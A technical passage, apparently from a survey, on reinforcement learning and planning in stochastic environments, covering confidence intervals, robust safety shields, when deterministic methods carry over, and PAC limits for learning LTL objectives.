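In a model with many transitions, all the intervals must be correct at once. The standard method divides the permitted error probability δ equally among the m intervals, so each has an error probability of at most δ/m. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, and is therefore at most δ.

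With 1,000 transitions and δ = 0.05, each interval is allowed an error probability of 0.00005. The Hoeffding margin after 2,000 trials grows from 0.030 to 0.051, so the ledge narrowly fails, with an upper bound of 0.101. It would pass after 2,120 trials with the same fall rate. The number of trials per action therefore grows slowly with the size of the model, although every uncertain action in every state needs its own trials.

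Some transitions need no share of δ. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that an action with one outcome needs no estimate, and one with two outcomes needs only one interval because the probabilities sum to 1. The ledge example therefore needs a single interval. Probabilities inside an end component also don't matter for computing how likely the agent is to reach a goal. Together with better intervals, these reductions cut the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

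A program that keeps collecting data also has to divide δ over time. Many programs sample, compute intervals, and sample again if the intervals are too wide, using the full δ in every round. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. They prove that with standard intervals, if the rounds continue forever, the probability of eventually computing an interval that excludes the true value can be 1. Reusing the full δ invalidates the correctness proofs of several earlier methods.

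One fix is to halve δ in each round. If the rounds are equally long, however, the required confidence rises as fast as the data accumulate, so with 1,000 trials per round the Hoeffding margin never falls below about 0.019. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are sequences of intervals that are all simultaneously correct with probability 1 − δ, however long sampling continues. These exploit the fact that successive estimates share most of their data. The group's tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best tool.

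### A shield built from intervals

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use learned intervals to build a shield. They sample every action in every state of a simulator and compute Clopper-Pearson intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. They solve the robust Bellman equation on the product of this model and an automaton for the safety formula. The shield keeps the worst-case risk of the whole run within the limit, partly by tracking how much of the allowed risk remains. They use PPO to train an agent with the shield in place. If all the true probabilities lie within their intervals, every policy the shield permits is safe in the real environment.

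The shield's model needs to include only what affects safety. In the Pacman task, the coins can form up to 2²⁸ patterns, but they don't affect whether the ghost catches the player. Leaving them out reduces the model to 4,624 states.

| Environment | Safety requirement | Allowed risk | States in the safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast download at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 | 1,040 |
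| Media streaming, alternative | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Bomb gridworld | Never enter a bomb cell | 0.5 | 225 |
| Bomb gridworld, LTL | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for another step | 0.01 | 4,950 |
| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 0.05 | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 0.5 | 4,624 |

The first streaming task is a weak test of robustness, because the number of fast downloads depends only on the agent's own choices.

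Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times. They compared their robust shields with one built from the true probabilities and one built from point estimates, which treat the observed frequencies as exact. With few samples, agents using the robust shields were safer than required but earned low returns. With more samples, their returns approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents using the point-estimate shield often earned high returns with few samples, for instance in Pacman, but they frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples gave such wide intervals that no robust shield could meet the limit.

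The measured safety rates come from 15 test episodes per configuration, averaged over three random seeds. A policy that fails 10% of the time, twice the limit for Pacman, has a 21% chance of completing 15 episodes without a failure. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the proof, and the experiments are more informative about how much the caution reduces return.

### Learning from old records or during training

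A simulator that can start from any state is often unavailable. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses a fixed dataset collected by an earlier policy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model while the agent trains and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

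| | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Galesloot and colleagues | Brorholt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Simulator, every action in every state | Records of an earlier policy | The agent's own training |
| Possible transitions | Known, or a known p_min | Known | Known |
| Intervals | Clopper-Pearson, 95% overall | Hoeffding, 90% overall | A heuristic without a guarantee, by default |
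| Risk that the shield limits | Whole run | From the current state onwards | Next 100 steps from the current state |

The offline and adaptive shields do not count risks that the agent has already taken, so the total risk of a run can exceed their threshold. If no action meets the threshold, both allow the actions closest to the safest one available. The offline guarantee applies only if some action always meets the threshold.

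Galesloot and colleagues combine their shield with safe policy improvement, which changes an existing policy only where the records contain enough data. They ran each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks, the largest with about 118,000 states. The shield helped most when data were scarce. At every dataset size in their version of Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than the unshielded runs as a whole. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Unshielded policies also failed to reach it, and they took unsafe actions.

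More data sometimes made the earlier policy perform worse behind the shield. As the intervals narrowed, more actions passed the fixed threshold, including risky ones that the wider intervals had ruled out. The wider intervals had provided part of the protection at small sample sizes, so a threshold that suits a small dataset may be too lenient for a large one.

Brorholt and colleagues tested five environments, with 100 repetitions of each configuration. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at every step. Without a shield, the final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes. With the adaptive shield it never failed, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In Gravity, where the agent collects checkpoints near a gravity well, the adaptive shield cut the failure rate from 99.2% to about 4%. A shield computed from the true probabilities had a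 similar failure rate but a reward of 19.86, compared with 8.27 for the adaptive shield.

The adaptive shield did not always keep risk below its 5% threshold. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the final policy failed 8.3% of the time. The intervals stayed too wide for most actions to pass, so the shield mostly relied on its fallback rule. It also kept the agent on the first route that looked fairly safe, even if a less explored route was safer.

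Brorholt and colleagues also tried Hoeffding intervals with a 10% error, but their algorithm uses the full 10% at every update. Each shield has its own guarantee, but after ten updates the permitted errors sum to 100%, so there is no guarantee that all ten shields were sound. Confidence sequences would be a natural replacement.

### When the adversary is too strong

Critics object that the robust Bellman equation lets the adversary choose separately for each state and action, although real errors often have a common cause. Suppose a robot must cross two ledges, and the wind makes one safer whenever it makes the other more dangerous. The fall probabilities are x and 0.1 − x, with x between 0.02 and 0.08, so the total risk is at most about 0.098. An adversary that chooses separately sets both probabilities to 0.08, which gives a risk of 0.154, so a shield with a limit of 0.1 rejects the plan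 even though its real risk is within the limit.

This error is safe because adding impossible combinations to the set can't invalidate a guarantee. Assuming independence also keeps the problem tractable. Suilen and colleagues report that for discounted rewards, evaluating a fixed policy takes polynomial time if the sets are convex and independent, but is NP-hard if they can depend on each other in arbitrary ways. If dependencies are allowed only between actions in the same state, evaluation still takes polynomial time, but the best policy may have to choose its actions at random.

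When the sets are independent and the policy is memoryless, an adversary that can change its choice at every visit to a state has no advantage over one that cannot, because the distribution that is worst on the first visit is also worst on every later one.

Wide intervals are a more practical problem. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that their shield may block an action with a high reward and a small true risk. Better formulas and more trials both narrow the intervals, but an agent that learns on the job can't easily get more trials of an action that its shield blocks. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps where it explores at random. When they made exploration obey the shield, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. They also tested optimistic shields, which assume the best distribution in each set and block an action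 only once the data show that it is dangerous. Both remedies expose the agent to risks during training that a robust shield is meant to prevent.

### What the confidence level leaves out

A 95% confidence level covers only sampling error, the chance that the trials were unrepresentative by bad luck. If all 2,000 trials took place on dry rock, the upper bound of 0.080 doesn't apply to wet rock, and further trials on dry rock won't help. All three shielding methods assume the true transition probabilities stay the same.

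The robust guarantee allows the fall probability to change between crossings as long as it stays inside its interval, because Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the adversary pick a different distribution after every history. A designer who expects larger changes can widen the interval by hand, but the extra width is based on the designer's judgement and has no confidence level.

A wrong state description is harder to detect. Suppose the ledge is icy on one day in ten, with a fall probability of 0.5, and safe on other days. The average fall probability is 0.05, and trials spread over many days would give a narrow interval around it. But if the detour floods in icy weather and the agent takes the ledge mainly on those days, its risk of falling there is close to 0.5. The interval is correct for the average day, but the model is wrong because its state leaves out the weather.

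If the designer can list the possible conditions, a multi-environment MDP can represent them as a finite set of complete models, such as one for dry conditions and one for icy conditions. The adversary must pick one model at the start and keep it throughout. The agent may need memory to act well, since past outcomes are evidence of which model it is in.

Other uncertainties can't sensibly be given a probability. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives human behaviour as an example and uses a model that assigns probabilities to sets of states. In its case study, a robot on a hexagonal grid moves forward correctly with probability 0.8. When it does, it enters one of two cells, depending on its exact position, which it can't sense. The planner uses the 0.8 as given but assumes the robot enters the worse of the two cells.

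## Which deterministic results carry over to stochastic environments

Opponents, exact probabilities and intervals all make planning harder. A designer could avoid this extra work if methods built for deterministic environments still gave the right answer when outcomes are random. Some do, but often only under narrow conditions. Several of the failures occur because the method treats random outcomes as if the agent could choose them.

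### Fixing the random inputs

Any MDP with transitions written as s' = f(s, a, w) can be made deterministic by drawing every value of w that an episode will need before the episode begins and storing the list in the state. All later transitions are then deterministic, and the only randomness left is in the initial state. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) describes this construction and credits it to Ng and Jordan (2000).

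This does not mean that deterministic algorithms work everywhere, because the best policy in the new model can use the list, which fixes every random event in advance. Suppose an agent guesses the result of a fair coin toss and earns 1 if it is right. Once w is fixed, the coin's result is part of the state. The best policy then always earns 1, while a real agent earns 1/2 on average however it guesses.

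In general, let J(π, w) be the return of policy π when the random inputs are w. Then

E_w[max_π J(π, w)] ≥ max_π E_w[J(π, w)].

On the left side, the agent can choose a different policy for each w, whereas on the right it has to use one policy for all of them. The two sides are equal exactly when a single policy without access to w is optimal for almost every w.

Fixing the inputs is still a sound way to evaluate a policy that can't see them, because the average of J(π, w) over many draws approaches the policy's true value. A designer can compare policies on the same fixed draws if there are enough draws for the number of policies. For example, with a single draw of ten coin tosses, one of the 1,024 possible sequences of guesses is right every time, but it would do no better than the others on new tosses.

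The same problem can spoil training data. Developers sometimes train a neural network to imitate a search program that copies a simulator's full memory and looks ahead from the copy. If the memory includes the state of the random number generator, the program can predict random outcomes that the network can't. Jiang shows that such demonstrations can be useless. Suppose good play raises the probability p that the last room is room A rather than room B, and each room has its own correct button. A network that can't tell the rooms apart does best by raising p and pressing A's button. The search program can tell them apart, so it always wins regardless of p, and its moves before the last room may be arbitrary.

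### Planning in hindsight

Hindsight optimization uses fixed random inputs to plan. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning*, describe the basic method:

1. Draw several futures. Each one fixes the outcome of every action in every state at every time step, up to a horizon.
2. For each available action and each state it may lead to, use a deterministic planner to find a plan in each future.
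3. Average the plans' costs for each of these states, then weight the states by their true probabilities to get an expected cost for the action.
4. Take the action with the lowest expected cost, observe the next state and start again.

In the ledge example, step 3 assigns the ledge its true expected cost. Unlike FF-Replan, the method therefore takes the detour whenever the penalty D for ending in Pit exceeds 80. An earlier version of the planner also solved some "probabilistically interesting" problems.

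However, the method uses true probabilities only for the first action. From the second step onwards, it plans separately for each sampled future, with all random outcomes fixed in advance. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.8 or enter a room and guess a coin toss, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess. The planner finds the correct guess in every sampled future, so it values the room at 1 and chooses to enter, but the agent then earns only 1/2 on average. The choice between two actions can still be right if the method overestimates both by about the same amount.

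Planning for every action in every sampled future is slow, so Yoon and colleagues first plan from the current state in each future and then evaluate only the actions that begin one of these plans. They also give an example where this shortcut fails. One action is certain to lead to the goal, in two steps. Each of N other actions reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The safe action begins a plan only in futures where all N risky actions fail, because otherwise one of them reaches the goal sooner. With ten risky actions and 30 sampled futures, the chance that the planner evaluates the safe action at all is only about 3%.

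Another improvement exploits the deterministic parts of a problem. For example, suppose a robot has to carry balls between two rooms. Picking up a slippery ball works half the time, but carrying it next door, dropping it and coming back always works. When the plans for all the sampled futures begin with the same actions, the robot executes those actions without planning again. With these improvements and one other, the planner was competitive with the winner of each past competition on that competition's problems.

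### Noise that the best controller can ignore

In one important family of problems, the agent can leave the noise out of its model and lose nothing. Suppose a robot is at distance x from a marker, moves by u, and is then pushed by a random amount w:

x' = x + u + w.

The cost is the square of its new distance plus the square of its movement. If w has mean 0 and variance σ², the expected cost is

(x + u)² + u² + σ².

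The robot can't affect σ², so the best move is u = −x/2 with or without noise. The same argument works for longer tasks, starting at the last step and working backwards. The lowest expected cost from x is always a multiple of x² plus a constant, and the noise changes only the constant, so the best move from each x stays the same. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. It holds for any number of dimensions if the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic, the controller observes the state, there are no constraints, and the noise is additive, with a mean of 0 whatever has happened before and a variance that the controller can't affect. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian.

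The rule for choosing u from x carries over, but the list of moves it would produce without noise does not. With σ = 1, a robot that follows a fixed list drifts by about 10 units over 100 steps, because the random pushes add up. If the robot instead moves halfway to the marker from its current position at every step, its typical distance from the marker stays near 1.15 units.

Small changes to the problem break the result. Suppose the noise scales the robot's movements, so that x' = x + (1 + w)u, and the cost depends only on the distance. The expected cost is then (x + u)² + σ²u², and the best move is −x/(1 + σ²). Without noise, the robot should move all the way to the marker, but with σ = 0.5 it should move only 80% of the way.

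A hard safety constraint is a bigger problem, because the right target then depends on the size of the noise, which the controller has to account for. Suppose the noise is again additive and Gaussian, movement carries no penalty, and the marker is on the edge of a cliff. The controller computed without noise moves the robot to the edge, where the next push sends it over half the time. The robot has to aim 2.33σ short of the edge to keep the risk at each step below 1%, and about 3.7σ short to keep the total risk over 100 steps below 1%. GurobiPlan, the planner that replaces each random quantity with its mean, has no such margin unless its designer adds one.

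### Squared Bellman error

Learning algorithms have a similar problem with noise. Many of them estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The Bellman equation requires Q(s, a) to equal the expected value of the target

y = r + γ max Q(s', a'),

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the next action a'. A natural way to learn Q is to adjust it until the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y is as small as possible over the recorded steps.

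If transitions and rewards are deterministic, y has one value for each s and a, and the squared difference is 0 exactly when the equation holds. Jiang notes that this method then always converges, whereas the more common Q-learning can diverge when a neural network or other approximation represents Q. If the next state is random, the average squared difference is

(Q(s, a) − E[y])² + Var(y).

The variance of y depends on Q, so the algorithm can reduce the total by making the values of the possible next states more alike, even if this makes them wrong.

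Suppose Start leads with equal probability to Win, which gives a reward of 1, or Lose, which gives 0. The correct values are 0.5 for Start, 1 for Win and 0 for Lose, and their average total squared difference per run is 0.25. Values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 reduce this to 0.125, the minimum. The algorithm therefore learns a value of 0.75 for Win, although every visit to Win gave a reward of exactly 1. An agent that relied on these values would prefer a certain reward of 0.8 to a move to Win.

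More data of the same kind doesn't help. The standard remedy, double sampling, draws two independent next states for the same state and action, computes a difference with each, and multiplies the two differences instead of squaring one. The average product contains no variance term. But the learner has to return to exactly the same state to get the second sample, which, as Jiang points out, is usually possible only in a simulator. Storing the random inputs in the state doesn't solve the problem either, because the algorithm would then estimate the values of an agent that knows those inputs in advance.

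Bellman residual minimization became attractive again with language models because their token-by-token transitions are deterministic. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) relies on this to train models to reason, and sums the residuals over a whole response before squaring. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) adopts the same method but attributes the double-sampling problem to non-linear transitions. Linearity is irrelevant, because a deterministic transition adds no variance even when it is non-linear. Determinism justifies the method only for single-turn tasks.

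### Imitating runs that went well

Another group of methods avoids the Bellman equation. Return-conditioned learning trains a model on recorded runs to predict the action from the state and the run's total return. To act, the agent asks the model for the action that would go with a high return. The Decision Transformer, from 2021, is the best-known example. With unlimited data, the agent's policy for a target return g is

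π(a | s) = β(a | s) P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

where β is the policy that produced the records. The agent thus favours actions that often came before a return of g, whether through skill or luck.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives small examples of the difference. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.95, while a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Both actions appear equally often in the data. Only the gamble can give 1, so an agent conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles and earns 0.05 on average. In the ledge example, an agent conditioned on the lowest recorded cost, which is 1, always takes the ledge because only lucky crossings have that cost.

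A target of 0.95 would fix the first example, but sometimes no target works. Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and a bad one does so with probability 0.05, but the earlier policy chose the good action only 5% of the time. Half of the runs with a reward of 1 then came from the bad action, because the policy chose it so often. The agent therefore chooses each action half the time and averages a reward of 0.5, when it could average 0.95.

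Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method works under three conditions:

- **Return coverage:** at least a fraction α of the recorded runs from each initial state achieve the target return.
- **Near determinism:** at every step, the next state and reward differ from those of some deterministic model with probability at most ε.
- **Consistency:** the agent lowers its target by each reward it receives.

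With the right target, the agent's expected return is then within

ε(1/α + 3)H²

of the best possible, where H is the number of steps and each reward is between 0 and 1. If ε = 0, the agent is optimal. Otherwise, ε has to be small compared with α. In the example with the certain 0.95, both actions are within 0.05 of being deterministic, but only 2.5% of the recorded runs pay 1, so the bound is useless. Long tasks are also demanding. With H = 100 and α = 0.1, a guaranteed loss of at most 1 out of a possible 100 requires ε below about 1 in 130,000.

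Determinism alone isn't enough in practice. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic four-state problem in which at most one recorded run in 10^(H/2) is good enough to learn from, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is one in ten billion. A method based on the Bellman equation needs only records of individual transitions, since it can join the good part of one run to the good part of another. Such methods did better on most of the benchmark tasks in their experiments, even though none of the tasks had random transitions.

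Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that imitating success is safer than these failures suggest, provided that "success" means what the designer wants. If each run either succeeds or fails, and the agent exactly copies the actions from successful runs, its success rate can't fall, even when transitions are random. In the example where no target works, imitation raises the success rate from 9.5% to 50%, which is still far from the best possible. The gain can be tiny. With two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

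The gamble on a return of 1 made the agent worse because "earned exactly 1" was a poor definition of success. Russo proposes scaling returns to between 0 and 1 and labelling each run a success with probability equal to its return. The safe action then accounts for 95% of the successes, and the agent earns 0.905. Many developers instead count all runs with returns above some threshold as successes. In Russo's simulation with 100 actions, a moderately high threshold worked better than the probabilistic labels because it picked out the one reliably good action. A very high threshold favoured volatile actions with mediocre average returns and made the agent worse.

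Random transitions also cause a problem when the imitation is imperfect. Successful runs include states that the agent reached partly by luck, and copying its actions may not lead to those states again. The model may therefore have learned most about states that the agent will rarely visit. Russo shows that this mismatch disappears when transitions are deterministic, as they are when a language model writes an answer without interruption.

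*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the problem as favoring actions with a high upper tail of returns over those with a high mean. According to the survey, return conditioning is optimal if the environment is nearly deterministic or the target matches the return of an optimal policy. The second condition is not sufficient, because no target works in the example.

The Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer replaces each run's return with a worst-case return, so that the agent doesn't favor actions that succeeded only because the opponent was weak. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that these worst-case returns, too, are accurate only if transitions are deterministic.

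### Control as inference

Some researchers treat choosing actions as statistical inference, which lets them use inference algorithms for control. They weight each run by its probability multiplied by the exponential of its total reward, then infer which actions are likely in a run drawn according to these weights. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that this is exact inference when the dynamics are deterministic but approximate, variational inference when they are stochastic.

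The ledge example shows what goes wrong with exact inference. The weights favour lucky outcomes as well as good actions, so the calculation treats a fall as something that hardly ever happens in a good run. Its effective cost for the ledge is

1 − ln(0.95 + 0.05e^(−D)),

which is never more than about 1.05, however large the penalty D for ending in Pit. The true expected cost is 1 + 0.05D, or 51 if D is 1,000. Exact inference would therefore still prefer the ledge to the detour, which costs 5.

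The variational version keeps the transition probabilities at their true values and adjusts only the policy. The effective cost then becomes the ordinary average, 1 + 0.05D, and the agent can no longer assume lucky outcomes. According to Russo, practical algorithms such as Soft Actor-Critic solve this version. The two versions agree if every action has only one possible outcome, because the logarithm then undoes the exponential.

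### The effective horizon

Researchers first established the effective horizon result for deterministic environments and then relaxed the assumption of determinism. Algorithms such as PPO and DQN explore largely at random and often succeed, although in theory they should fail. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, an agent with A actions and T steps may have to try almost all Aᵀ sequences. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a measure that predicts when random exploration succeeds.

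"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" assembled 155 deterministic environments (67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen games and 33 gridworlds) and computed every state and transition. In 104 of them, the best action in each state was the one with the highest average return if the agent acted at random afterwards. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

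Their algorithm GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy) uses this property. It builds a list of actions one at a time:

1. Replay the actions chosen so far, to return to the same state.
2. For every possible sequence of the next k actions, run m episodes that begin with it and then continue at random.
3. Average the returns for each sequence and add the first action of the best sequence to the list.
4. Repeat until the list covers all T steps.

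GORP takes T²Aᵏm steps in total, or T²A^H, where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN each solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps.

Across the 155 environments, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. These correlations were higher than those of four earlier bounds. With the best cutoff, the measure correctly predicted in 86% of environments whether each algorithm would succeed within 5 million steps.

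Laidlaw and colleagues chose deterministic environments partly because a list of actions is enough to solve them. The agent doesn't need a neural network that generalizes across states, a kind of generalization that theorists understand poorly.

### From GORP to SQIRL

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu et al., 2023) added sticky actions to the same 155 environments, with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. GORP fails in most of them for two reasons. Its open-loop plan can't respond to random outcomes, and replaying the same actions no longer leads to the same state, so step 3 averages returns from many different states.

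The property GORP relies on mostly carried over to the sticky environments. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. The problem was therefore estimating these values when the agent may never see the same state twice.

The new algorithm SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning) replaces both steps that depend on determinism. It uses regression to fit a function that predicts the return of random play from any state and action, instead of averaging returns from one state. It then works backwards for k − 1 steps, each time fitting a new function to the reward plus the highest predicted value in the next state, instead of comparing fixed sequences of k actions. This is ordinary value iteration on learned functions, and it allows a different next action for each outcome. Because SQIRL uses regression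 to estimate an average target, random outcomes don't bias it the way they bias squared Bellman error, where the algorithm adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation at once.

The proof requires a regression method that predicts accurately on new data from the same distribution as its training data. The number of steps then grows exponentially only with a stochastic version of the effective horizon, k + log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is the smallest gap between the values of the best and next-best actions after k − 1 backward steps. Allowing stochastic transitions multiplies GORP's bound by about Td/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the functions the regression can fit and ε is how far the policy may fall short of the best expected return.

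In the sticky environments, PPO reached the best possible return in 96 cases, DQN in 76, SQIRL in 69 and GORP in 26. In the deterministic versions, PPO succeeded in 95 and DQN in 117, so the added randomness seems to have hurt DQN much more than PPO, although the two sets of experiments used different settings. SQIRL succeeded in 85% of the cases where both PPO and DQN did, and in none where both failed. The number of steps SQIRL needed had a correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN.

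The 85% figure supports the claim that PPO and DQN succeed mainly where a little lookahead is enough. It doesn't show that SQIRL is a practical alternative, because Laidlaw and colleagues searched for the best k and m separately in each environment. Sticky actions are also only one kind of randomness, with the same probability everywhere.

Later work applied the property to language models, where transitions are deterministic again. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal if transitions are deterministic, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, and each answer is either right or wrong. A positive value means that some continuation leads to a right answer, so a model that always chooses the action with the highest value keeps such a continuation available until it reaches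 the end.

The proof fails if success can depend on chance. Suppose one action wins half the time whatever the agent does next, and a second action leads to a choice of ten buttons, only one of which wins, but does so every time. Random play wins 50% of the time after the first action and 10% after the second, so an agent that acts greedily on these win rates takes the first, although the second can win every time. One step of value iteration (k = 2) corrects this, because it values the choice of buttons by the best button rather than the average.

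### How close to deterministic is close enough

| Deterministic result | When it carries over | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with the random inputs fixed | One policy that can't see the inputs is best for almost every draw | Guessing a coin toss is worth 1 in hindsight and 1/2 in fact |
| Use the controller computed without noise | Linear dynamics, quadratic cost, additive zero-mean noise, no constraints | A marker on the edge of a cliff |
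| Minimize squared Bellman error | Two independent next states for each recorded step | A state that always pays 1 gets a value of 0.75 |
| Imitate the runs with the highest return | Deviations are very rare compared with runs that reach the target | A 5% chance of 1 beats a certain 0.95 |
| Choose actions by exact inference | Only after fixing the true transition probabilities | The ledge seems to cost at most 1.05, however bad Pit is |
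| Act greedily on the random policy's values | Enough lookahead, with regression in place of a fixed plan | A lucky half beats a choice of ten buttons |

The most direct test of determinism is to repeat the same action from the same state and see whether the outcome changes. The state has to repeat because, as Jiang shows, a learner that sees each state only once can't distinguish random outcomes from outcomes that depend on the state in a complicated but fixed way. The tester must also draw new random inputs each time, because restoring a simulator's full memory, including its random number generator, makes every environment look deterministic.

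If n repetitions all give the same outcome, the tester can be 95% confident that the probability of a different one is below about 3/n. To bring that bound down to the 1 in 130,000 from the return-conditioning example, the tester would have to repeat an action about 390,000 times in each state and get the same outcome every time, which few testers could do outside a small simulator.

A designer with a simulator can instead measure how much the randomness matters for the task. The average cost of optimal plans made with full knowledge of the random outcomes w is a lower bound on the average cost of any real policy. A policy whose average cost is close to this bound is close to optimal, and knowing w in advance would reduce its cost only slightly.

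Suppose the penalty for ending in Pit is only 1. Always taking the ledge costs 1.05 on average, and an agent that could foresee each fall would do no better, since even a fall costs less than the detour. If the penalty is 100, an agent with foresight would take the detour only when it was about to fall, at an average cost of 1.2, but the best policy without foresight always takes the detour, at a cost of 5. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so the larger penalty alone makes the deterministic shortcut harmful. A safety threshold still needs a separate check.

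## What finite data can certify about an unknown environment

Repeated trials with the same outcome can show that any other outcome is rare, but not that it is impossible. When a requirement covers an unlimited run, a tiny probability of another outcome can lead to a completely different result than a probability of zero.

Suppose a pump moves from the state Working to the state Broken with probability ε at each step. The chance that it still works after t steps is (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is always 1 if ε = 0 and tends to 0 as t grows if ε > 0. The probability that the pump eventually breaks is therefore 0 when ε is zero and 1 for any positive ε, however small.

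A pump that fails with probability ε at each step runs for n steps without failing with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If n is one million and ε is one in a billion, this is about 99.9%, even though the pump is certain to break eventually. Increasing n doesn't solve the problem, because for any n, a pump with ε = 1/(100n) produces the same data as a perfect pump about 99% of the time. No rule for deciding from the data whether a pump is perfect can therefore be right 95% of the time for both pumps.

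A deadline removes the jump, because the probability of breaking within H steps is at most Hε. After a million steps without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3 in a million, so the risk over the next 1,000 steps is below 0.3%. Discounting has a similar effect, since it gives little weight to the distant future. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) explains that this is why the number of samples needed for objectives with a deadline or discounting doesn't have to depend on the transition probabilities.

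### Which formulas an agent can learn

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. They use a standard called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning:

- The agent collects N samples. For each one it may pick any state and action, and it observes a random next state.
- It then outputs a policy, which may use memory.
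- With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's chance of satisfying the formula must be within a chosen tolerance of the best possible.
- N must be at most a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/δ and 1/tolerance, and the same polynomial must work for every MDP.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is harder than learning in a setting where the agent can jump to any state, so an impossibility result for the easier setting also applies to ordinary reinforcement learning.

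The theorem is that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Avoid the pit for the next 100 steps" is learnable, but "always avoid the pit" and "eventually reach the goal" are not.

The proof of impossibility uses two environments in which the agent starts in state g and must reach state h. It has two actions, and each leaves it in g with probability 1 − p. In one environment, the first action leads to h with probability p and the second leads to q with probability p. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent can't leave h or q. Repeating the action that can lead to h succeeds with probability 1, and repeating the other never succeeds.

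Until the agent observes an exit from g, its data are identical in both environments. No policy can have more than a 50% chance of success in both, so in at least one of them the agent's output is wrong at least half the time. The probability of observing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The agent can therefore meet the standard only if (1 − p)ᴺ/2 ≤ δ, which gives

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

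For δ = 0.05, the bound is 230 samples if p is 0.01 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. It grows without limit as p shrinks, even though the number of states and actions stays the same.

Yang and colleagues extend this to every formula that no fixed number of steps can decide. For each such formula, some sequence of labels satisfies it if repeated forever, but after any number of repetitions a different continuation could still violate it, or the same holds with satisfaction and violation swapped. They attach these labels to longer versions of the two environments, so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching h. For "always avoid the pit", labelling q as the pit is enough. Conversely, they convert a formula with a fixed horizon into a reward over finitely many steps, for which PAC algorithms already existed.

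They also ran several published LTL learning algorithms on the two environments, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. An agent may still learn an excellent policy in a particular environment, but its designer cannot determine in advance how many samples are enough to rely on that policy.

### Extra knowledge that restores a guarantee

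The most common remedy is to assume a known lower bound p_min on every nonzero transition probability. If a transition exists, n trials all miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To bring this down to δ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min).

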